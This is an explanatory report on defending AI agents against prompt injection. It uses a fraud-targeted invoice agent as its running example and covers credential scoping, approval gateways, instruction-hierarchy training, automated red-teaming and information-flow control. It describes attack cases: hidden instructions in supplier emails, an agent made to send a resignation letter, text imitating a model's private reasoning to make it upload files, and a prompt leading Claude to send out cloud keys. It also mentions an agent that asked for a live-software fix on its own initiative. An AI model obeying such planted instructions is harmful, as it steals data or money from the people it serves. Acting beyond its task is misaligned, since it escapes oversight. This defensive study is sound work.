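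The harness then exchanges the task token for a credential that lasts a few minutes and works only with the payment system. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for giving one application limited access to another, supports such exchanges. Inside the payment service, a still narrower transaction token can fix details such as the amount, so a thief who found one in a log file could not use it to request a larger payment. The model itself never sees any of these credentials, so it cannot reveal them. Kasselman and colleagues make this a firm requirement. In NVIDIA's tests, testers could often persuade agents to reveal secrets in the chat, even where network limits stopped the testers from sending them out directly.

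Next, a gateway compares the requested payment with the task's scope, company policy and any approval it needs. The payment system checks again that the account belongs to the supplier and that the amount is within the limit. OpenAI recommends placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, and a check inside the payment system also covers requests that bypass the gateway. Both checks must run on every request. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, a customer support agent relies on access decisions made at start-up, so an attacker who compromises its scheduling component can use those old decisions to reach account-management functions.

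When the task ends, the agent's credentials expire, so a thief who finds them afterward cannot use them. But a false note in the agent's memory would outlast the task, so OpenAI advises reviewing lasting effects at this point as well.

If the agent passes part of the job to another agent, the second should never gain more authority than the first. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) expresses the last agent's effective authority as the intersection of the sets of actions allowed to each member of the chain, C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ, excluding any expired permissions. Suppose a manager may read invoices, pay them and email suppliers; the invoice agent may read and pay invoices; and a helper agent may read invoices and email suppliers. When the helper works for the other two, it can only read invoices.

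### Why a valid credential is not enough

The fraudulent payment request in the earlier sample record could have carried a genuine, unexpired credential for the payment system. That credential would show who is calling and that the caller may use the system, but not that anyone authorised this payment to this account.

NVIDIA's testers repeatedly found agents that held individual employees' credentials but answered any authorised user of the internal network. A junior employee could have asked an agent holding a director's credentials to open the director's files, and the file system would have received only those valid credentials. NVIDIA recommends restricting each agent to named users and matching its permissions to those of whoever is using it.

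Rules about amounts and accounts are easy to check, but a task is harder to define. The invoice agent's attempt to renew the document-signing subscription broke no rule about amounts or vendors. Stopping it required someone to have first turned "process supplier invoices" into a rule that excludes new contracts. Kasselman and colleagues leave how to translate a task into specific permissions outside the scope of their proposal. This is a large omission, because the rest of the sequence can only enforce the permissions this step produces. If a model does the translation after reading the supplier's email, the fraudster may be able to influence the permissions too.

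### Sandboxes, network limits and approved tools

Credentials limit what an agent can do in other systems. A sandbox limits what it can do on the machine where it runs, by confining it to an isolated environment such as a virtual machine. Sandboxing matters most for agents that can run commands, an ability NVIDIA considers the most serious risk in an agent that attackers can reach. Approving only a short list of safe-looking commands gives limited protection because, for example, the command to install a software library also runs code that the library's author wrote. An agent that cannot run commands may still be able to edit a settings file that another program later executes, so NVIDIA would let it write only to a folder from which nothing runs. The invoice agent does not need to run commands, so its deployer can leave that tool out.

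Outgoing traffic needs its own limits, because a deceived agent can do less with stolen data if it can't send the data anywhere. The usual advice is to block every destination except the few that the task requires. For the invoice agent, these might be the vendor database, the payment system, the mail server and the model provider. But data can also leak through any permitted destination, as it did in EchoLeak. The invoice agent's confirmation emails could carry stolen data, so the mail server should check their recipients against the vendor file.

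Companies also need to decide which tools an agent can use, and which functions of each tool. Searching a ticket system carries less risk than changing its records. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends a list of approved tools and versions. OpenAI advises blocking any new action or destination until the tool's owner has reviewed it.

In Microsoft's example of the bank-detail service, however, the attacker changed only the description that the model reads, so a review has to cover descriptions as well as functions. Software can do part of this by comparing a tool's description with the approved copy and blocking the tool if they differ. That comparison would not detect a vendor changing what the service does with the data but not the description.

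### Approval, stopping and revocation

Some actions are too consequential for an agent to complete without human approval, even within these limits. OpenAI lists changes to live systems, movements of sensitive data, and significant financial or external actions. For the invoice agent, the deployer might require approval for a new bank account, a payment above £5,000 or any new contract. The Australian Signals Directorate insists that designers or operators, not the agent, decide where approval is necessary. If the agent decided, an injected instruction could cause it to treat a payment as routine and skip approval.

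Approval also has to reach the system that enforces it. If an employee clicks "yes" in the agent's chat window, the agent's software reports that click, and compromised software could report one that never happened. Kasselman and colleagues therefore propose that the company's authorisation server prompt the employee directly, for instance through a phone app, and issue a new grant only if the employee agrees. They acknowledge that the existing protocol for this doesn't suit approvals needed partway through a task. The request should state the action's proposed effect and destination, such as "pay £8,000 to a new account ending 7719", though that helps only if the approver reads it. OpenAI prefers a temporary grant for the approved action over a permanent increase in the agent's authority.

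When something goes wrong, a company has to stop the agent and revoke its credentials, and these are separate operations. Suppose the security team shuts down the invoice agent at 09:15. A helper agent may still hold a token that the payment system will accept until 09:30. If the team revokes the token but leaves the agent running, the agent can continue any work that doesn't depend on that token, and a payment already under way may still go through. OpenAI says responders should be able to do both and should then check that the delegated work has stopped.

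Short-lived credentials help because they expire even if nobody notices the attack. Revoking access sooner requires alerting other systems. Kasselman and colleagues recommend an existing standard for sending these alerts, and would require any system that receives one to stop relying on saved decisions and tokens. Even immediate revocation can't recall a payment that the bank has already accepted.

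### KedgeFlow

*KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, October 2026) sets out a more detailed design for enforcing approvals, dealing with what can go wrong between approval and execution. An agent might receive approval for one action and submit an altered version. Two tasks might use the same approval at the same moment. A system might carry out a request but lose the reply, so the agent tries again and the action happens twice. The examples come from managing servers, but the same failures could send the paper supplier's £4,200 to another account or pay it twice.

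In their threat model, the attacker can control everything the agent proposes, including the details of each request, and can resubmit old approvals. The agent holds no credentials for changing the protected system. The attacker can't alter the policy, the service that issues approvals, the shared record of used approvals, the gateway or the protected system's own checks, and can't bypass them to reach that system. The guarantees depend on all of these assumptions.

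In KedgeFlow, an agent first submits an exact proposal, such as a payment of £4,200 to one account. A separate controller checks it against policy and independent evidence, then signs a grant for that action alone. Each grant draws on a single-use allowance. The gateway checks that the request matches the grant in every detail and marks the allowance as used. It then obtains a credential for the target system, confirms that the policy still permits the action, and sends the request. If the reply is lost, the allowance stays used, so the agent can't simply try again. This might delay a supplier's payment, but a lost reply would not lead to a second payment.

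He and Yu prove two properties under their assumptions. No allowance can be claimed twice, because the shared record changes from unused to used in one indivisible step. Every request the gateway sends also has a matching grant and comes after a claim and a later authorisation for the same attempt. Neither property guarantees that the approved action was good or that the target system carried it out exactly once.

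The system that receives an agent's request can run its own check, which can vary in strength. In the strongest form, the system checks a condition and makes the change in one step. For example, a payment system may confirm an account and pay it in a single operation. In a weaker form, the system checks first and acts afterwards, so the facts can change in between. The weakest form only observes the effect after the system has accepted the request.

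He and Yu tested a working version. In one test, groups of 32 or 128 simultaneous callers made 6,560 attempts to use 82 allowances. One attempt succeeded for each allowance, and the shared record refused the other 6,478. Another 12 scripted scenarios covered attacks and other failures. The gateway refused forged approvals, altered requests and grants meant for another gateway, all before using any allowance. When 32 calls presented the same grant at once, the target made only one change. When the testers deliberately dropped a reply, the gateway refused the second attempt. Three attempts to reach the target directly also failed. In another scenario, the testers set a policy that was too permissive, and KedgeFlow carried out the harmful action.

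These results show that the software follows its specification in the cases tested, but they are weak evidence of how often it would stop real attacks. The tests ran on one workstation against a simulated target, with a script instead of a language model acting as the compromised agent. He and Yu did not test real business systems, recovery from crashes, or whether a company could close every route around the gateway. Closing those routes may be the hardest task in practice, because the company would have to find every employee login, old key and administrative tool that can also make a payment.

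### How far standards have come

Most of the parts needed to limit what agents may do already exist. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, written by one of the IETF proposal's authors, argues that "we don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap." Companies have used identities, tokens and token exchange for ordinary software for years, so the claim is largely true of those. It is less true of turning a task into permissions or asking for approval partway through it, which the proposal leaves unresolved.

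The IETF's working group on identity for running software has since adopted the proposal, which means the group has agreed to develop the text. By September 2026, a working-group draft had replaced Kasselman and colleagues' version. The text is not yet an IETF standard, and the July version was meant only as guidance on combining existing standards.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at a similarly early stage. Its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), lists basic questions, including whether an agent's identity should change with each task and how companies should issue and revoke its keys. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a NIST talk in November. The announcement still describes the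 project to demonstrate these controls as "planned".

Respondents to a separate NIST consultation on agent security widely agreed that established security principles still apply but need adapting for agents (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*). In September NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting access tokens, and in October it issued *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which deals specifically with agents. A deployer can build the sequence described above today, but it can't yet buy products certified against a common standard for agent identity and expect them to work together.

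### Permitted actions that add up to a forbidden one

Even when every rule is perfectly enforced, an agent can cause harm by combining permitted actions. The invoice agent may read prices to check invoices and email suppliers to confirm payments, so it could leak one supplier's prices to another using only permitted steps. It could also split a £12,000 payment into three of £4,000 to keep each under the £5,000 limit.

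Tallam argues that commonly used policy engines, such as Open Policy Agent and Amazon's Cedar, are poorly suited to this because they decide each request separately. They can determine whether an agent may send an email, but they keep no record of what it read earlier. A company can supply that history with each request, though Tallam considers this slow and prone to error. KedgeFlow has a related limit. He and Yu describe a service that needs two of its three servers running. Two agents each get approval to shut down a different server. Each approval is reasonable alone, but together they leave only one server running, and KedgeFlow's present design does not coordinate them.

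Tallam proposes keeping a record of each session and writing rules that depend on it. The rules could then stop an agent that has read confidential material from sending anything outside the company for the rest of the session. The system could also pause the agent, reduce its permissions or ask a person, whereas an ordinary policy engine can only allow or refuse. In tests, the core software calculated delegated authority correctly every time and made decisions in a few millionths of a second. Tallam has not yet tested the full design with a live agent.

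Catching simple combinations of actions doesn't require a new architecture. A payment system can detect a split invoice by adding up each day's payments to a supplier, even if the policy engine keeps no record of them. OpenAI recommends testing tools in combination before deployment, especially access to sensitive data together with a way to send it out. Current policies can catch combinations that someone has anticipated, provided that some system keeps the necessary history, but they are much weaker against unanticipated ones.

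Rules based on a session's history can also be too broad. The invoice agent reads confidential prices in almost every task and then has to email a supplier, so a ban on sending after reading would stop it doing its job. A more precise rule would have to track which data went into which message. A rule limited to one session would also miss the false bank details that the agent saved in March, because the payment that relies on them happens in June.

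## The case for making models harder to deceive

A ban on sending email after reading prices is too broad because it blocks payment confirmations as well as leaks. A clerk could tell the two apart by reading the message. Developers who work on the model itself argue that a good enough model can do the same, and that much of what companies want from agents depends on this kind of judgement.

Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, argued in a March submission to NIST that an agent is useful because it works out for itself how to finish a task. If a person had to approve every step, that person might as well do the work. The same resourcefulness can cause harm that permissions don't prevent, because nobody could list in advance every route an agent might find. Anthropic describes an agent with no email access that passes on a message by editing a calendar invitation. Another has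 no access to the personnel system but works out salaries from budget documents and offer letters that it is allowed to read.

The model can't always judge these cases either, because the answer often depends on context it can't see. Anthropic therefore trains Claude to ask for clarification. *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes training scenarios that put the model in an ambiguous situation and reward it for pausing. According to the Anthropic submission, Claude asks for clarification on 16.4% of turns in the most complex tasks, more than twice its rate in the simplest ones. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always stop at the right moments.

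The invoice agent also has to read what strangers write, because they send its invoices. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares such an agent to a customer service worker, who acts for an employer while members of the public try to mislead them. OpenAI expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist this better than a person, though using one won't always be feasible or affordable. It also reports the encouraging result that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the trained model refuses, though this leaves out attacks that nobody noticed.

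Improvements to a model also reach every company that uses it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company found a new kind of attack on its Atlas browser, retrained the browser's model and sent the new version to all users. A small firm with no gateway or security team would get the same retrained model as a bank. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* makes a more modest version of the point, that the model has to make up for any missing controls on an agent's surroundings.

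Companies whose agents are built on the same model share its weaknesses, so a fraudster who finds wording that deceives one company's agent can try it on all the others.

### Whose instructions prevail

Early language models often gave an application developer's instructions no more weight than text from a stranger. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), a paper from OpenAI, identified this as one of the main weaknesses behind prompt injection and proposed training models to rank the sources of their instructions. Under this method, a model can still follow some instructions in an untrusted message. Willison noted in *23rd April 2024*, a blog entry on the paper, that some of these instructions are harmless and that refusing them can make the product worse. For example, the invoice agent should comply if a genuine supplier asks it to quote a reference number with its payment.

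OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the current order of priority, with system messages first, followed by developer messages, user messages and tool results. System messages come from the model's provider. The deployer's standing instructions to the invoice agent would normally go in a developer message, and the supplier's email would arrive as a tool result.

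*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines the rule formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions at rank i. At each rank, starting from the highest, the set of allowed responses becomes Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any response is in both sets, and otherwise stays the same, Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁. Suppose the deployer has written "pay only accounts in the vendor record". The model follows the genuine supplier's request for a reference number, which is compatible with that instruction, but ignores the fraudster's instruction to use a new account because it conflicts.

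This rule applies only when instructions conflict. If the deployer had written only "pay supplier invoices", paying the new account would satisfy both instructions, so the rule would not exclude it. A deployer therefore has to state its limits clearly even when the model follows the hierarchy perfectly.

The model's harness also has to keep text from different sources separate. If it pastes the supplier's email into the user's message, the fraudster's words get the same rank as the user's. People can make the same mistake. In an exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and asked them to run it. The prompt's routine steps included an instruction to read the employee's cloud login keys and send them to an outside address, and Claude followed it on nearly every attempt. Because the instruction came from the user, the model had no lower-ranked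 text to distrust. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

### Training a model to follow the hierarchy

Developers teach this ranking mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces responses, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The simplest method is to generate conflicting instructions and reward the model for obeying the higher-ranked one, but OpenAI found three problems with it. The model may fail because the task is hard, not because it misjudged the ranking. A second model acting as the judge can make mistakes. And the model may learn to score well by refusing almost everything.

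Guo and colleagues built a training set to avoid these problems. Its tasks are simple, such as keeping a PIN secret or answering in a fixed format, and a short program grades each one. Each task has a blank for a lower-ranked message. An attacking model without safety guardrails fills in the blank, tests the message on the model in training, and revises it based on the result, up to a fixed number of attempts. The model in training then answers the final message several times, the program scores the answers, and training adjusts the model. Because the attacker works against the latest version of the model, its attacks become harder to resist as the model improves.

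Some of the tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and the model loses marks for refusing them. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out, the model resisted attacks slightly better, but its average helpfulness score on safety tests fell from 0.77 to 0.61. An overcautious invoice agent might refuse to process any email that mentions bank details.

After training on the full set, OpenAI's small model GPT-5 Mini also did better on kinds of conflict that the set did not contain. This matters because no training set can include every fraudster's email. The trained model did slightly worse in ordinary conversation, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%, although OpenAI's announcement lists this result under the heading "No capability regressions".

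### Training against an automated attacker

Attacks written by people are valuable but scarce. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) explains that a model trained on a small collection of them soon learns to resist those patterns but remains vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. OpenAI therefore trained another model to generate attacks.

An earlier attacker, which OpenAI used on the Atlas browser in 2025, planted an email telling the agent to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI trains new versions of the model on successful attacks like this one, concentrating on those that the current version fails to resist. It also uses the attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model.

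GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is a much larger version of this idea. GPT-Red and a varied group of defending models train at the same time. One round works roughly like this:

1. OpenAI's software sets up a task, chooses a place where outside text enters, and gives GPT-Red a goal such as stealing a key.
2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, sees what happened and revises it.
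3. The software checks that the attack uses only what a real attacker could control. An invalid attack earns nothing.
4. The final attack goes into the task, and the defender carries on working.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack succeeds. The defender earns one for resisting and for completing its original task, so it gains little by refusing to work.
6. Training adjusts both models, and another round begins.

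The invoice email is close to what this training covers, since The Hacker News (2026) lists fraudulent payment instructions among the sample attacks. GPT-Red also produced attacks that human testers might not have thought of. In one example from OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a search result contained text written in the style of the target model's private reasoning. The text cited an invented rule requiring the model to upload a folder to an outside address. GPT-5.1 followed the instruction, but GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, dismissed the text as a strange insertion and continued its task.

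OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on a business agent, an Andon Labs vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red made the live agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 to sell for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order. An attacker who could build a close enough copy of an invoice agent could prepare in the same way.

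Adversarial training on this scale is work for a large developer because it requires access to the model's weights, many realistic tasks, and, in GPT-Red's case, as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs. OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally because the same skills would help criminals. A deployer can report attacks and move to a newer model, but that model may also behave differently in other ways. Clinton (2026), in *Zero risk isn't the job*, gives an example from Anthropic, where he is deputy chief information security officer. When his team moved an agent that helps with technical incidents from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else, the agent on its own initiative asked another agent to write a fix for the company's live software. A person reviewed the fix before it took effect.

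The typical weakness of this training is that a released model stays fixed while attackers keep learning. When Guo and colleagues froze their trained model and trained a new attacker against it, the attacker had little success at first but steadily improved. OpenAI's training also gives GPT-Red control of only a single tool result or a limited set of files, so a fraudster who spread instructions across several emails would be using a method the model had not practised against.

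### Marking text from outside

A harness can make outside text look different from the deployer's instructions. The Frontier Model Forum describes techniques that transform untrusted text so that its origin is obvious to the model, and cites a 2024 method called spotlighting. For example, the invoice agent's harness might insert a rare symbol between the words of every supplier's email, and the standing instructions might say that text containing the symbol is only information. The hidden sentence about the new account would then reach the model with the symbol between its words.

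A deployer that controls its harness can do this without retraining the model. A developer can also build the distinction into the model itself. Guo and colleagues mention a 2024 proposal to add to each token a learned signal that records whose message the token came from. An attacker can't type that signal into an email, but using it requires changing and retraining the model.

The model can still ignore the marks, and attackers can imitate any signal it relies on. Guo and colleagues tested an attack that inserts a fake system message into lower-ranked text, and GPT-Red exploits a similar confusion by imitating private reasoning. A deployer would need to remove any copies of its chosen symbol from incoming emails before adding the marks.

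The marks can also get lost. For example, the false note the agent saved in March may reappear in June as the agent's own memory, with no symbol in it. Anthropic describes a related problem with helper agents. When a helper passes on an attacker's text, the main agent is likely to trust that text more than it would have trusted the original email.

As a simpler reminder, some deployers repeat their own instructions after the outside text. This helped GPT-5 Mini before Guo and colleagues trained it on the hierarchy. After the training, reminders and other additions improved the model's resistance to deception less and reduced its ability more, and some made both worse. A deployer that upgrades its model should check whether its old safeguards still help.

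### Classifiers on inputs, outputs and activations

A classifier is a model trained to sort material into categories, in this case attacks and ordinary content. Anthropic uses classifiers on Claude's inputs, outputs and activations, which are the internal numbers it computes as it processes text.

An input classifier would scan the supplier's email before it reached the invoice agent's model. For its browser agent, Anthropic scans all untrusted content for hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons, and adjusts Claude's behaviour when it finds an attack. Such a classifier should recognise white text that contains instructions for AI systems. It can be small and fast because it doesn't have to do the agent's work. Anthropic accepts the delay of checking tool results before Claude reads them, because a successful theft would appear in the log as an ordinary authorised request.

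An output classifier examines the model's response. The one Guo and colleagues tested reads the whole conversation and rates, from one to five, how well the response follows the hierarchy. For the invoice agent, it would read both a request to pay the account ending 7719 and an instruction to pay only accounts on file. This gives it more context than an input classifier that reads only the email. However, Guo and colleagues used the same model as both agent and monitor, so an email that misled the agent could also mislead the monitor.

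A deployer can run classifiers on inputs and outputs itself, and companies such as Meta and Microsoft offer them. Reading activations requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents its model has to rely on the developer to do it.

Input classifiers have the most trouble with attacks that resemble ordinary messages. OpenAI reproduces a 2025 email that looked like routine correspondence about a company reorganisation. It included a list of tasks and stated that the reader's AI assistant had full authorisation to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". To recognise this email as malicious, a classifier has to detect a lie, often without the information it would need. OpenAI says that filters placed between an agent and the outside world don't usually catch such attacks. A stricter filter would also block more legitimate email, since suppliers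 sometimes change banks and colleagues send each other lists of tasks.

### Why developers combine these methods

The developers acknowledge that these methods reduce the risk without removing it. OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and Wallace and colleagues call robustness "far from solved" even after the work on GPT-Red. Clinton writes that attack success rates keep falling but are "not zero". Anthropic warns in its submission to NIST that any security design that depends on perfect model behaviour will eventually fail.

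They reply that this is why they use several layers, since an attack that gets past one may fail at another. Anthropic's browser extension, for example, combines training and classifiers with limits on access, a list of blocked sites, and confirmation before certain high-risk actions. Guo and colleagues found some support for layering. Their output monitor did little against a fixed set of attacks on the trained model, but an attacker that was still learning made slower progress when the monitor was present.

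A second layer of defense adds less protection if it fails on the same emails as the first. Suppose, for illustration, that a model follows the instructions in one malicious email in 50 and a classifier misses one in ten. If the failures were unrelated, one malicious email in 500 would get past both. But an email subtle enough to mislead the model is probably also harder for the classifier to catch, and fraudsters will look for such emails.

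The fraudster could, for instance, leave out the hidden text and write from the supplier's real mailbox to say that the company has changed banks, giving the new account and quoting last month's invoice number. If the deployer hasn't forbidden new accounts, there is no conflict for the hierarchy to resolve. Adversarial training can't teach the model to reject all such emails without also rejecting genuine ones. The marks show that the text came from outside, but so does every invoice. The input classifier detects no suspicious command, and the output classifier detects nothing wrong because the payment fits the task. A model trained to ask when it is unsure might still stop and refer the change to the finance department, where someone would have to ring the supplier on a number already on file.

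## The case for systems that hold when an agent is deceived

Calling the supplier would stop the fraud, but the call happens only if the model decides to pause. Some researchers would take that decision away from the model. Like David C, they doubt that developers can ever fully prevent prompt injection, and a fraudster can keep sending emails until one works. The company therefore has to build the system so that outside text can't determine a payment, even when it deceives the model.

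In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose the design principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. They note that researchers have spent over a decade trying to make image-recognition models resist deliberately altered pictures, without solving the problem. They therefore doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, and they look for narrower agents that can.

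Ordinary permissions give only partial protection when an agent is deceived. Suppose the invoice agent is allowed to update vendor records because finance staff sometimes ask it to. When it tries to add the account ending 7719, the vendor database receives the same credential and command whether the number came from the head of accounts payable or from the fraudster's email. To allow the first and refuse the second, the system has to track where the number came from.

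### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The simplest way to apply the principle is to avoid giving one agent a dangerous combination of abilities. Willison explains EchoLeak by a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) lists 14 earlier cases, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to ChatGPT Operator in February 2025. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the way data could be sent out.

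A company that connects its own tools can't count on a vendor to do this. MCP encourages people to combine tools from different sources, and a single tool may supply all three parts of the trifecta. GitHub's official MCP server, for example, could open private code, publish changes and read public issues that anyone can post. The route by which data leaves can also be hard to spot, as it was in EchoLeak. Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security. He advises people who combine tools to avoid the trifecta entirely.

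The trifecta covers only the theft of data, and the fraudster who sends the invoice email wants money. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers both. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- it can process untrustworthy input;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate externally.

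An agent that needs all three may still run, but only if a person approves its actions or another reliable check validates them. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because an agent that can change things, for example by making a payment, can do harm even if no data leaves the company.

The invoice agent has all three properties. Its deployer could accept email only from trusted senders, but that wouldn't stop a fraudster who writes from a real supplier's mailbox. Removing its access to the vendor database and payment system would leave the agent with little to do. The remaining option is to restrict its actions, so that it can pay only accounts on file or must wait for a person to approve the payment. Meta suggests similar limits for an email assistant, which could send new messages only to trusted recipients or after someone has checked the draft.

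In an addition to *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected that one permitted pair is still dangerous, because an agent that reads untrusted input and can change things may do harm without touching private data. For example, an agent that reads public comments and edits the company's website could publish a fraudster's bank details as the company's own. Meta acknowledges that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, and describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

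The rule also depends on what counts as a session. Meta would let an agent browse the web and then open internal systems, provided it loses the ability to communicate externally before opening them. A new session clears the model's context but not its saved memory. The false bank details that the invoice agent noted in March would enter its June session as if they were the company's own information. Deployers who follow the rule therefore have to treat memory as untrusted input whenever outside text could have shaped it.

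### Choosing the actions before reading the email

Both rules apply to the agent as a whole. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to divide it into parts, so that one part reads text from strangers and a different part chooses what to do.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Which listed action it picks, if the user is hostile |
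| Plan-then-execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads any outside text | The details of those calls, such as the wording of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about that one document |
| Dual LLM | A planning model refers to outside text only by name, and a model without tools reads it | The values that the reading model returns |
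| Code-then-execute | The planning model writes a whole program, which ordinary software runs | The values inside the program |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | The first step, such as a database search |

One of the paper's examples is an assistant that searches a set of files for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounting department. In a simple design, an attacker could plant a file with instructions that make the assistant send them other files. In the map-reduce version, a separate model checks each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. The attacker can still get the planted file counted as an invoice, but a realistic fake invoice would have achieved that anyway.

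The right pattern depends on the job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the action-selector for a customer service chatbot, which can work with a short list of actions. For an email and calendar assistant, which resembles the invoice agent, they suggest plan-then-execute, dual LLM or code-then-execute.

A fixed plan isn't enough to protect the invoice agent. If the plan is to read the email, find the account number and pay, the fraudster can put their own account number in the email and the agent will pay it without departing from the plan. The system has to control the details of each action, such as which account is paid, as well as the choice of actions.

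### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues proposed a way of doing both in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind. Willison, who had seen "alarmingly little progress" in two and a half years of discussion, thought that it finally broke the pattern. Their system, CaMeL, is an example of code-then-execute. Applied to the invoice agent, it would work like this:

1. A planning model receives the trusted request and nothing else. For the invoice agent, this is the deployer's standing instruction to pay suppliers' invoices, not the email that sets the work off.
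2. The planning model writes a program in a restricted language similar to Python.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
4. When the program needs a fact from the email, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The answer goes into a variable that the planning model can't read.
5. The interpreter keeps track of where every value came from, including values computed from other values.
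6. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those origins against the company's policy. It then makes the call, blocks it or refers it to a person.

The program might look like this:

```
email  = mailbox.next_unread()
amount = reader("What total does this invoice ask for?", email.body)
vendor = vendor_file.find(address=email.sender)
payments.pay(account=vendor.account, amount=amount)
```

The fraudster's hidden sentence reaches only the quarantined model, here called `reader`, which can't call the payment system. `reader` may return the wrong amount, but it can't add a line to the program. If the planning model had mistakenly written a program that also gets the account number from `reader`, only the policy check would protect the payment. The interpreter would have a record that the number came from an email and could refuse the payment. The Frontier Model Forum classes CaMeL's guarantees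 as deterministic because the interpreter runs this check without having to recognise an attack.

### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control, which tracks where values come from, is an old idea in computer security. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES. Every piece of data has a label that records its integrity and confidentiality. Integrity is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), depending on whether an attacker could have influenced the data. Confidentiality specifies who may read the data, and can be a list of people.

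When the agent combines data, the result gets the stricter label. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted, written T ⊔ U = U. Only those who may read every source may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

The conversation that the planning model works from also has a label. If the supplier's email entered the conversation, everything the model requested afterwards would be untrusted, including the payment. FIDES therefore stores the body of the email in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name, which the model can pass to a tool without seeing the contents.

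Sometimes the planning model needs information about the contents to choose its next step. It can send a quarantined model a question with a restricted answer, such as whether the email contains an invoice. A yes or no carries one bit, which leaves very little room for an attack, so a deployer may let the agent act on it. The planning model can also open the whole email, but its later requests will then be untrusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the main difference from CaMeL, whose plan can't depend on what its tools return.

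### A policy for the invoice agent

A policy sets the lowest integrity that the system will accept for each part of a tool call. For the invoice agent's payment tool, it might be:

| Part of the call | Integrity required | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The decision to pay | Trusted | An email must not be able to start a payment outside the plan |
| Account | Trusted | It decides who gets the money |
| Amount | Untrusted accepted | It comes from the invoice |
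| Reference | Untrusted accepted | It comes from the invoice |

In the notation of Kolluri and colleagues, a call with label ℓ and arguments labelled ℓ₁ to ℓₙ may go ahead only if ℓ ⊑ π and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every argument, where π and πᵢ are the policy's limits. The relation T ⊑ U means that trusted data may go wherever untrusted data may, but not the reverse. The account ending 7719 comes from the body of an email, so its label is U, but the policy's limit for the account is T, so the system refuses the payment. Better wording doesn't help the fraudster, because the check compares only labels with limits. Having a model summarise or reformat the email doesn't help either, since the result is still untrusted.

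In FIDES, the result of a lookup inherits the labels of the search terms. If the agent searched the vendor file for a company name it had read in the body of the email, the account on file would be labelled untrusted, and the policy would block legitimate payments as well. The program above searches by the sender's address instead. Costa and colleagues point out that mail servers can authenticate such addresses, so a deployer could label them trusted. A fraudster who had broken into the supplier's mailbox would then cause a payment to the supplier's real account.

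Updating the vendor file needs a similar rule, or the fraudster could have the agent change the record first and wait for the next invoice. Suppliers sometimes change banks, so a person has to be able to lift the restriction, which Kolluri and colleagues call endorsement. After ringing the supplier, someone in finance would mark just the new account number as trusted, and the agent could then save and use it.

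Labels can also allow confirmation emails that a ban on sending after reading would block. For email, the policy requires every recipient to be a permitted reader of the message. Finance staff and the paper supplier may read the supplier's invoice, so the agent can send the supplier a confirmation based on it. Only finance staff and a rival may read the rival's prices. Only finance staff could read a message based on both the invoice and the rival's prices, so the system would refuse to send it to either company.

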